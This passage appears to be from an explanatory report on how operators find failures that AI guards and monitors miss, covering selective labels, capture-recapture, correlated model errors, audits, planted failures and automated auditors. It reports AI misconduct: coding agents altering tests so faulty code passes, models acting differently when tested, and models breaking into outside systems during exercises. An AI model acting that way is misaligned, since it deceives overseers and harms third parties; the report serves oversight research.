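Nearly all the early methods made some of their decisions at random, so the learner occasionally accepted something it would otherwise have rejected. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* presents the first widely applicable method that doesn't need randomness, but it still has to accept things to learn about them. The theory also counts every mistake equally, which is reasonable for apples and spam. For a guard that protects a company's main database, one wrongly allowed action could do more harm than thousands of wrongly blocked ones,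 so allowing actions in order to learn about them is too risky.

### What the next version learns from

Both biases grow when an operator repeatedly retrains a guard on its own record. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes this cycle for decisions such as loans. A lender uses a model to score applicants and sees repayment outcomes only for applicants who scored high enough to get a loan. The model also affects how people behave, so the next applicants may differ. The simplest update uses only the accepted applicants, but the current model selected them.

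Suppose an operator responds to the altered test by blocking all changes to test files. Most successful solutions by coding agents include a legitimate change of this kind, so the logs contained many before the ban and will contain none after it. If the operator then retrains the guard on recent episodes that ran to completion, the data will contain no evidence that the ban is too broad. If the agent also learns from its experience, it may stop proposing changes to tests, and then the record of blocked actions will not contain that evidence either.

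Failures that people seldom discover stay in the data with the wrong label. If nobody notices that the system altered a test, the episode is labeled safe, and a guard trained on it learns to accept such edits. More generally, training any system on its guard's verdicts can leave it with exactly the failures that the guard can't detect.

The two biases do not cancel out, because they affect different actions. One makes the guard too lenient towards dangers that are hard to notice, and the other keeps it too strict about actions it already blocks. A guard's record may therefore look good even if it lets through almost every altered test and refuses most legitimate corrections.

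Experiments on guards that learn usually leave these biases out. For example, Kim and colleagues call the feedback in LiSA's simulation sparse because the guard gets no feedback on cases it got right, but every error it makes is discovered.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that reports in live use may arrive late, depend on each other or be wrong in systematic ways. Their experiments with false reports flip each correction independently at random, so they don't cover this. Random mistakes in reports partly cancel out as reports accumulate, but a kind of guard error that users never report stays missing from the data however long the guard runs. It would be easy to make the simulation more realistic by passing on, say, half of the corrections for one kind of guard error and 2% for another, while still testing the guard on both.

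## What can be known about failures that no one has discovered?

Giving rare discoveries more weight can't correct the record for blind spots, the kinds of failure that nobody ever notices. An operator would still like to know whether the guard has such blind spots and how much harm they do.

### Two worlds with the same record

Suppose a coding agent often replaces the library that a company uses to generate random numbers for its password-reset links. The change is harmless if the new library's numbers are as unpredictable as the old one's. But suppose thieves can predict them and take over a few accounts every month. The victims assume they fell for a scam somewhere else, and nobody ever connects the thefts with the agent.

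The operator's record contains the agent's logs, the users' complaints and the confirmed misses. The argument that no method can find this blind spot from the record has five steps:

1. The method uses nothing except the record.
2. Nobody discovers the failure, so it adds no confirmed misses to the record.
3. The failure doesn't change the rest of the record either. In both worlds the agent makes the same edits, the guard allows them, and users complain about the same things.
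4. The two worlds therefore produce identical records.
5. A method that receives identical records gives identical answers.

So any method that reports the blind spot in the harmful world also raises a false alarm in the harmless one. Randomizing the method doesn't help. If it reports a blind spot with probability p, it is wrong with probability p in the harmless world and 1 − p in the harmful one, and at least one of these probabilities is 50% or more. A longer record or a more capable model doesn't help either, because the argument doesn't depend on how the method works.

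The real chance of discovering such a failure may be tiny rather than zero, but this makes little practical difference. If the failure happens 100 times a month and people discover one case in a million, the operator will wait more than 800 years on average for a recorded case.

Step 3 is easier to challenge because harm often leaves traces. If the thieves request thousands of reset links, the logs of the two worlds differ, and a search for unusual traffic might detect the requests. Fewer failures can go unnoticed when an operator records more outcomes, although, as with monitored expectations, someone has to think of recording them.

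Statisticians face the same limit when they estimate the size of a partly observed population, such as the civilians killed in the Kosovo war. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, explain that two models can fit the observed cases equally well and still give arbitrarily different totals. The difference comes from what each model assumes about the unobserved cases, and researchers can't test that assumption with the data. They conclude that researchers who can't justify such an assumption shouldn't publish an estimate.

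### What outside knowledge adds

Operators don't have to rely on the record alone. A security engineer who reads the new library's source code may see at once that its numbers are predictable, and can then tell the two worlds apart. This is consistent with the argument, because the engineer's knowledge of random numbers was never in the record. Operators can learn about blind spots, but the knowledge has to come from outside the record, and if the engineer is wrong, they can't discover the mistake by checking the record.

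Failures can be similar in more than one way, so similarity to recorded misses can't by itself identify undiscovered failures. With both the altered test and the predictable library, the agent weakens a protection while the visible work still succeeds. A guard that learned this general pattern from altered tests might flag the library too. But a guard could also learn from the same misses that the danger lies in edits to test files, and then it would allow the library. Both ideas of similarity fit every recorded miss, so there is no reason in the record to prefer either.

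An operator could test an idea of which failures are similar by hiding one known kind and checking whether the others predict it. The result would be useful evidence about the kinds of failure that people discover. The known kinds may resemble each other partly because the same people found them in the same way, so the result would be much weaker evidence about the kinds people miss. Similarity can still justify a closer look at the library, which may be all the operator needs.

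### Estimating how many discoveries will be new

The record does contain evidence about kinds of failure that nobody has discovered yet but that somebody would discover sooner or later. Suppose an operator sorts 200 discovered misses into kinds and finds that 12 of the kinds occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next discovered miss will be of a new kind:

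kinds seen exactly once / discovered misses = 12 / 200 = 6%

This works because one of the 200 misses, picked at random, can stand in for the next discovery. Its kind is new to the other 199 only if it occurs once in the full set, and the chance of picking such a miss is 12 in 200. At this rate, the operator can expect about 17 more discoveries before finding a new kind.

Software testers can use the same estimate to judge when to stop. *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzers, programs that test software by generating huge numbers of inputs. The chance that the next input does something new is an upper limit on the chance that it exposes a new vulnerability. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that this gives testers a limit even when they have found no errors. But the limit covers only inputs from that fuzzer, and an attacker may try very different ones.

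The estimate assumes that the misses are independent draws from an unchanging source. Even then, 200 is a small sample. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that the estimate is within

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

of the true share with a probability of at least 1 − γ, where N is the number of observations. For 200 misses and a probability of 95%, that is 36 percentage points, which is hardly a guarantee at all. For 20,000 misses it is 3.6 points. The guarantee holds for every possible mixture of kinds, so the error will usually be much smaller.

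The answer also depends on how finely the operator sorts the misses. Many more kinds will occur only once if changes to tests are split by programming language than if they all count as one kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this effect in 1,533 short recordings of two people's movements. The share of recordings in thinly represented categories rose as the number of categories increased from 14 to 44 to 78.

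An operator can avoid drawing sharp boundaries between kinds of miss by asking how likely the next miss is to resemble one seen before. Yi (2026) proves in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods* that a version of the Good–Turing estimate works for any definition of similarity, and that its worst-case error shrinks as fast as the original's. The operator has to fix the definition before looking at the misses, because the guarantee doesn't cover a definition chosen afterward to make them seem alike.

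Whatever the definition, the 6% describes only the misses that people discover. In the harmful world, the agent could endanger ten thousand accounts without changing either the 12 or the 200. An attack that AdaptiveGuard's detector overlooked would not change them either. A narrow search can also produce a low estimate. An operator who reads only complaints about deleted files will soon stop seeing new kinds of miss, and the estimate will fall towards zero even though the guard has not changed.

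### Counting what two searches overlooked

Biologists count fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and checking how many of the next catch have marks. This method, capture-recapture, can also estimate how many misses two searches have both overlooked. Suppose one team finds 40 misses in the logs, another team working separately finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second team found half of the first team's 40. If it found half of all misses, its 30 are half of 60:

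40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the teams found 50 different misses, so an estimated 10 remain.

The calculation requires the two searches to be independent, and this most often fails because some misses are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 100 misses, 50 obvious and 50 subtle, and each team finds 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. Each team finds 50, and on average 34 of these are found by both. The estimate is 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74, even though the teams never influenced each other. It is too low because both teams found mostly obvious misses, and the large overlap makes it look as if they had found nearly everything. If the teams had tended to look in different places, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high.

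A third search allows for some dependence. In the formula below, n₁ is the number of misses that only team 1 found, n₁₂ the number that teams 1 and 2 found but team 3 didn't, and n₁₂₃ the number that all three found:

misses remaining = (n₁ × n₂ × n₃ × n₁₂₃) / (n₁₂ × n₁₃ × n₂₃)

This formula lets any two teams' searches depend on each other, but it assumes the dependence is the same whether or not the third team found the miss. Nobody can test that assumption without knowing how many misses all three teams overlooked. The table shows the average results for the same 100 misses.

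| Searches | Obvious misses found by each | Subtle misses found by each | Found in total | Estimated to remain | Actually remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 66 | 8 | 34 |
| 3 | 80% | 20% | 74 | 26 | 26 |
| 3 | 80% | 5% | 57 | 5 | 43 |
| 3 | 80% | 0% | 50 | 0 | 50 |

With rates of 80% and 20%, the third search happens to make the estimate exactly right. As the subtle misses become harder to find, the estimate falls while the number remaining rises. Once no team can find the subtle misses, they don't affect the estimate, even if there are 5,000 of them.

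Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004). Several inspectors read the same document separately, and the overlap between their findings helps to decide whether it needs another inspection. Briand, El Emam and colleagues found in *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. An operator who compares user complaints with one team's review has the equivalent of only two inspectors.

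In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found underestimates, and improved the results with a correction based on experience. But *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) reports that adjusting the estimates by the errors from earlier inspections had theoretical limitations, and that the data confirmed them.

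Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tried capture-recapture on a more favourable problem, estimating how many of AI agents' actions were missing from every log. In the main test, two programs replayed recorded sessions while Theodoro repeatedly shut down the relays that carried the log data. Theodoro then estimated the number of missing actions by comparing the surviving log entries with the final state of the system. The 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, or in 269 of 300 if the 23 runs that Theodoro excluded count as failures. Without the final state, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs.

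Theodoro also simulated what happens when the logs tend to lose the same actions that the final state doesn't show. A loss rate one fifth higher for those actions reduced the share of correct intervals from about 95% to 19%. The intervals hardly widened, so an operator would have had no warning. Misses are harder to count than actions, because someone also has to judge whether each action was harmful and whether two reports describe the same miss.

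### Separate programs with the same faults

In the 1970s, engineers proposed N-version programming on the assumption that people who work separately will make different mistakes. Several teams write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them agree on. If each of three programs fails independently on one input in 1,000, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

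Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on another million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate program that had passed several million tests.

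Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs if their failures had been independent. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and eight failed at once on two inputs.

About half of the 45 faults affected more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked only one of those cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when rounding matters. The specification didn't cause these errors. Shared teachers don't explain them either, because all the common faults the researchers had analysed involved students from both universities.

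The experiment covered one fairly small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. They also noted that a fault shared by all 27 programs and the reference program would have gone undetected.

If software must have a very low failure rate, testing can't show that it does. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could show that separately written programs fail independently at such low rates.

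### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models also have a lot in common, including much of their training text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. In a set of 349 models, the match rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models tended to share errors even across companies.

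Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models with a measure that allows for accuracy. This matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. The measure is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

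where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes into account how confident each model is. The more accurate the models, the more their mistakes overlapped, even between developers.

More recent models show the pattern too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always err together. With n judges and an average correlation of ρ, the panel contains about as much independent evidence as

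n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For these three, that is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4.

On 300 comparisons from a safety dataset, the three models were less accurate, and the correlation was 0.60. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly below their average individual accuracy of 71%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a larger gap between a majority vote of 15 models, which was right on 84% of the questions, and the best single model, which was right on 91%. For 98% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer.

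Adding weaker models to a panel can make it more independent, but doesn't always make it more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the equivalent number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The accuracy of the panel's majority vote rose from 67% to 71% on the safety data. On the general comparisons, however, the enlarged panel's vote was less accurate than that of the three leading models alone.

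### When a similar model judges the guard

An operator who has too many episodes to read may ask another language model to look for the guard's misses. How many it finds depends on whether it tends to be wrong about the same episodes as the guard. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept something false. If they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, that chance is

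p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the guard allows 20 of 100 unsafe episodes, and the reviewing model would also allow 20 of the 100. If their errors were independent, both would allow 4, so the reviewer would find 16 of the guard's 20 misses. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, both would allow about 13, and the reviewer would find only about 7. This reviewer would detect 80% of unsafe episodes in a general test, but only about 35% of those the guard missed. If its errors were identical to the guard's, it would find none. Nobody has shown that guards and reviewers have a correlation of 0.56, so an operator would have to measure the correlation on episodes that people have labelled.

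The same problem affects capture-recapture. Suppose the operator uses two similar models for the two searches, and each finds 50 of 100 misses. If the correlation between their results is 0.56, they have 39 misses in common, and the estimated total is 50 × 50 / 39, or about 64. Together they have found 61, so the operator would conclude that about 3 remain, when 39 actually do.

A guard can also look better than it is if a similar model grades it. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that model judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that all nine judges they tested favoured models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy.

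Choosing a reviewer from another company may not help much. In tests of 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Accuracy varied so much between pairs that it affected the share more than family did.

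Contradictions can expose some of the errors that models share. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more, so exactly one claim in each pair was true. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, and an observer can detect it without knowing which claim is false. After the researchers corrected for the models' general tendency to answer yes, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. An operator could similarly ask a guard and its reviewer separately whether a user authorised an edit and whether the user didn't. But if both models wrongly and consistently believe that the user gave permission, neither will contradict itself.

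Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose three models rate an agent's work at 7, 8 and 9 out of 10. The work may deserve an 8, with two of the models off by one point, or a 3, with the models' scores too high by 4, 5 and 6 points. The scores and the disagreement between them are the same either way, so this is another case in which two different situations leave the same record. To tell them apart, the operator needs a measure of quality from outside the panel, or a justified assumption about how the judges err. Another language model is a poor choice for that measure if it shares the panel's errors. For the altered test, the operator could count the days between the two dates.

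## How can a guard get cases that its own misses do not supply?

The simplest way for an operator to find misses that nobody has reported is to have someone read a random sample of the episodes the guard allowed. An episode in which the AI system altered a test is then as likely to be read as one in which it deleted a file.

### Reading allowed episodes at random

If a share p of all allowed episodes is unsafe, the chance that reviewers read n allowed episodes and find nothing unsafe is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n audits that find nothing unsafe, the operator can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 3/n of allowed episodes are unsafe. This limit is 1% after 300 such audits, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. At five minutes each, 30,000 audits take 2,500 hours, more than a year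 of one person's working time.

Even 1 in 10,000 may not be very reassuring. If the guard allows a million episodes a month, it could still be missing 100 unsafe ones. If it also correctly blocks 400 unsafe episodes that month, its miss rate could be as high as 100 in 500, or 20%.

Audits need far fewer checks to find a failure when failures are common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes random checks on whether researchers still understand the work that AI does for them. If a quarter of their contributions would fail, 17 checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. For failures that occur once in 10,000 episodes, reaching the same chance takes about 46,000 checks.

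*Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, gives the example of a program that looks for hate speech on web pages. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains any. If the program correctly classifies 95% of pages with hate speech and 95% of pages without it, someone has to read about 20,000 pages to find one piece of hate speech that it missed, or about 19,000 if they read only the pages it allowed.

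An operator can save effort by reading a larger share of the episodes that seem risky, for example 10% of those in which an agent changed an existing test and 0.1% of the rest. Each miss found in the first group then counts as 10 in the estimate of total misses, and each miss found in the second counts as 1,000. Unlike the weights for user reports, these weights are known exactly because the operator chose the sampling rates.

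However, reviewers don't recognise every unsafe episode. If they recognise a fraction r, the limit rises to about 3/(nr). The reviewing model in the earlier example found only about 7 of the guard's 20 misses, so r was 0.35. With that model, 30,000 clean audits would give a limit of about 1 in 3,500. For a kind of failure that no reviewer can recognise, r is zero and clean audits give no limit. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know that the new random-number library is predictable will approve that edit however often it comes up.

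### Planting known failures

To estimate r, the operator can mix known failures into the episodes that reviewers read. Software testers do something similar, called fault seeding. Suppose someone plants 50 bugs in a program, and the testers find 40 of them along with 24 bugs that nobody planted. If they also found 80% of the real bugs, there were 30 real bugs and 6 remain. This is capture-recapture with planted bugs in place of marked fish, and it underestimates the number of real bugs if the planted ones are easier to find.

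Planted failures can also show that a safeguard does nothing. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal assistant built from language models that has run continuously since March 2026. Wu discovered that 67 of its 827 automated checks on its own operation had been running empty commands for months, so could not have detected anything. Wu now deliberately breaks the system to prove that each check works. Engineers of large online services use the same approach, called chaos engineering, to test whether a service survives the loss of a part.

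Planting failures takes little work, since a few dozen altered tests in a sandbox would show whether a guard blocks them at all. But someone has to think of a failure before planting it. Wu reviewed 15 of the assistant's incidents and found that the automated checks had prevented none of them beforehand, but could block 87% of them from happening again. The first result is weaker evidence against the checks than it seems, because a failure they prevented would never have become an incident. Even so, Wu concludes that such checks are good at stopping known failures from returning, not at predicting new ones. A person reading the assistant's output found about 70% of the silent failures, while the automated tests kept passing.

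### Searching for confident mistakes

An audit finds only the failures that turn up in its sample, but people can also search for failures deliberately. In 2011, Attenberg and colleagues turned this search into a game. They invited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to find web pages that a program would misclassify. Players earned one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each mistake they exposed, with higher payments when the program had been more confident in its wrong answer.

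The first versions of the game didn't work well. Players had to wait for human judges to tell them whether they had succeeded, so the researchers added an instant reply from the program. Players then mostly submitted harmless pages that the program had flagged, which were easier to find than hate speech it had missed. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the program was wrong. The researchers had to split the game into two tasks, one for each type of mistake.

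In the final version, 27% of the pages submitted for the hate speech program exposed a mistake, compared with 9% in a random sample spread evenly over the program's confidence levels. For a program that detected adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. In about a quarter of the mistakes that players found, the program had classified the page as harmless with complete confidence. Most of the mistakes in the random sample were on pages classified with low confidence.

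These percentages don't estimate how often the programs fail, because the players chose the pages. But the mistakes the players found weren't just oddities, since they had patterns that a new model could learn. A model trained on these mistakes was of little use on those from the random sample, and vice versa. An operator who trains a guard on failures found by one kind of search therefore shouldn't expect it to improve much on failures that another kind would find.

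Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated the choice of which predictions to check. In one experiment, they trained a program to distinguish cats from dogs using only black dogs and cats of other colours. The program learned to go by colour and confidently labelled white dogs as cats. The search method grouped the images that the program had confidently labelled "cat" by their features and the program's confidence. It then asked a person for the true label of one image at a time, returning more often to groups where it had found mistakes but still trying the others. The search soon concentrated on white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and spent less effort on white cats.

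This found mistakes more efficiently than checking images at random or checking those the program was least sure about. It also did better than checking the images least like the training data, which resembles the way SESG looks for new threats. Lakkaraju and colleagues state that the method assumes mistakes cluster together and the recorded features can describe the clusters. Otherwise, no method can do better than a blind search. An operator could group allowed episodes by whether a failing test passed without any change to the code it tests, and altered tests would soon stand out. But grouping would not isolate the predictable library if the logs contain nothing about predictability.

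*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studied what happens when a program can't perceive the feature that matters. A program was trained to catch falling fruit in a simple game, then moved to a version where some of the fruit was bad. It couldn't tell which fruit was bad, so it had to learn which positions might be dangerous from a simulated supervisor who could. The table shows the F1 of its predictions for positions on which it had received no feedback.

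| Source of feedback | Supervisor objects to any imperfect move | Supervisor objects only to serious mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Positions chosen at random | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| The supervisor plays, then reviews where the program would have differed | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| The program plays, and the supervisor corrects it | 0.46 | 0.52 |

A supervisor who plays well stays away from bad fruit, so the program learns little about the positions close to it. When the program plays, it heads for the bad fruit until the supervisor stops it. Similarly, an operator won't find many altered tests in the logs of careful programmers, but would get more by letting the agent work in a sandbox and correcting it there.

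Random positions gave the best results in both columns, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that people rarely give feedback that way. They also note that one bad outcome proves a position dangerous, but no number of good outcomes can prove it safe, because the next fruit may be bad. Likewise, an operator can't conclude from a hundred legitimate edits that the next identical edit will be legitimate.

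### Automated auditors

Language models can now do much of this searching. To use Petri, a tool Anthropic released in October 2025, a researcher writes a short description of each situation to test, called a seed instruction. One model, the auditor, develops the situation and plays the users and software that the tested model deals with, and a third model scores the results. Testing an idea takes only minutes of hands-on work. With 111 seed instructions, Anthropic elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse from a set of 14 leading models.

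Such an audit tests the agent's model rather than its guard, but the operator can then run the guard on each unsafe episode the auditor produced. Any episode that the guard would allow is a miss that has harmed nobody.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted failures in the models themselves to find out how much auditors overlook. They trained each of 56 versions of one model to have one of 14 hidden tendencies, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and not to admit it. An auditor built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each version and made ten guesses at its tendency.

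| What the auditor could use | Runs in which a guess was right |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and the results of a standard Petri audit | 30.9% |
| Conversation and a tool that has the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% |

The Petri results helped the auditor notice some tendencies but made it miss others more often. It noticed excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without the results, but noticed a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the weak overall result to Petri's standard seed instructions, which mostly offered dramatic opportunities for sabotage. A stronger auditor would probably do better.

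Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the tendency. The best tool exposed it in more than 80% of runs when the model had learned it from documents describing the behaviour, but helped much less when the model had learned it from examples. The detection rate for planted failures may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate for failures that arise naturally.

Auditors have other weaknesses. *ANCHOR* (2026) warns that auditors asked to play malicious users may refuse, or fail to get harmful results, which makes the tested model look safer than it is. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that what an auditor elicits from a coding agent can depend on the background material it receives. The tested model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes more realistic seed instructions and a filter for implausible moves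 by the auditor, which together reduced signs of this awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. The added realism also made opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, and some models overlooked them.

A search can also start from a description of bad behaviour and look for ordinary requests that trigger it. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,300 patterns found this way in six models with downloadable weights. In one, a model encouraged a sick man to end his life to save his family money. Some patterns appear in only 1% of responses, so an operator would be unlikely to find them by chance. The search also exploited mistakes by the model that judged the responses, which at first counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouraging self-harm. People had to review examples repeatedly to correct it. The catalogue covers only replies to single messages,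 so it doesn't include cases such as an agent altering a test halfway through a job.

OpenAI searches real conversations instead. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using models to find conversations in which the user's mood gets worse and then check whether ChatGPT caused the change. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows when the user may have wanted to clear only some cells. The method can detect problems that users don't recognise, but it still depends on their reactions. It could miss a false report that all the tests pass, because a programmer who believes the report is likely to be pleased.

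### Four incidents that the audits did not predict

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into other organisations' computer systems in four incidents during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It says its audits before release still gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, because it had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits.

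Anthropic could easily reproduce the behaviour once it knew what to test. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Automated auditors can produce many variations of an idea, but they had not produced this one.

Finding the incidents was also difficult. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of exercises and found three. That search had overlooked a set of exercises with internet access, so Anthropic came across the fourth only later, while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator. It then searched about 481 million records, using a simple filter to select the 9.2 million that showed signs of an internet connection, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The result is strong evidence about failures that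 involve an internet connection, but the filter can't detect an altered test.

Anthropic then tested its safeguards on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The guard from Claude Code would have blocked two and missed the third, which counts as a miss even though the guard wasn't running at the time. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning would not have flagged the Mythos 5 incident, because it classified the exercise as simulated based on that reasoning. If Anthropic had relied on that monitor to search the records, it might not have found the case.

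### Constraints from a diagram of the system

An operator can also derive constraints before anything has gone wrong. One method for this is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), whose development Nancy Leveson led at MIT. According to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), the analysis begins with a list of losses to avoid and of hazards, the conditions that could lead to those losses. Each hazard is then restated as a constraint that forbids it. For the date function, the loss is that customers pay the wrong amount. The hazard is that the project accepts faulty code, so the constraint is that the project must not accept faulty code.

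The next step, as *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) explains, is to draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they get. The programmer instructs the agent, the agent edits the files, and both learn from the tests whether the function works. Because the tests are files too, the diagram shows that the agent can change the feedback the programmer relies on, even if nobody has seen an altered test.

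The analyst then asks how each action could be unsafe in four ways. The table applies them to changing a check.

| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't take it when needed | The programmer asks the agent to correct a wrong expected value, and the agent leaves it |
| The agent takes it when it shouldn't | The agent changes the 30 to a 29 so that the test passes |
| The timing or order is wrong | The agent updates an expected value before anyone has worked out the right answer |
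| The action lasts too long or stops too soon | The agent switches off a test while looking for a bug and never switches it back on |

The first row is a legitimate change that a guard must not block, the second is the original miss, and the last is a failure that a guard trained on altered assertions might never learn about. The analysis therefore shows the operator both why the constraint is needed and where it should stop. The final step is to ask what could cause each unsafe action, such as the agent treating passing tests as the goal.

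*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the same four questions to safety tools that use language models, and identifies hazards such as unlogged model calls. An operator could apply the questions to the guard too. By asking when the guard doesn't check an action that it should, the operator would directly find the exemption for edits inside the project, which let the altered test through.

STPA can find only the dangers that its diagram contains. If the analyst leaves out the build settings, the analysis won't reveal that an agent can disable a test there, just as the five-rule theory couldn't. If the diagram omits the link between random numbers and password resets, the predictable library will look harmless. The method also takes a lot of expert work, so engineers mainly use it for systems such as aircraft. Language models can draft much of the analysis, but a model that fails to treat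 build settings as a check when it judges an episode may also leave them out of the diagram.

### Reports of other people's misses

One operator may have seen failures that are new to another. Since 1976, US pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential reports of dangerous mistakes and near misses to a NASA programme. NASA removes the names and makes the reports available for others to study. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations if they report them promptly. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't show how often something happens. Each report comes from someone who was there and can describe what nearly went wrong, but when a test has been altered, the agent may be the only witness.

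Public records of AI failures often contain much less. One entry in the AI Incident Database reproduces a news story about ChatGPT lapsing into nonsense. It quotes some of the output and a statement that OpenAI had identified the issue. It doesn't give the inputs or explain the cause, so a reader can't use it to write a constraint that would prevent the failure.

Laws now require some reports. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The text of the law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires four things in a report:

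- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- "a short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the same four items for these reports.

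The altered test would almost certainly not qualify, since these laws are about catastrophic risks, serious injuries and models that escape their developers' control. If it did, an adequate statement might be "A coding agent changed a test so that faulty code passed." An operator couldn't tell from this whether the programmer had asked for the change, what the agent could see or how the guard had judged the edit. A constraint based on it could be too broad or too narrow, and the operator would have no episode to test it on. Other operators may not see even that sentence, because California exempts the reports from its public records law. The state may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

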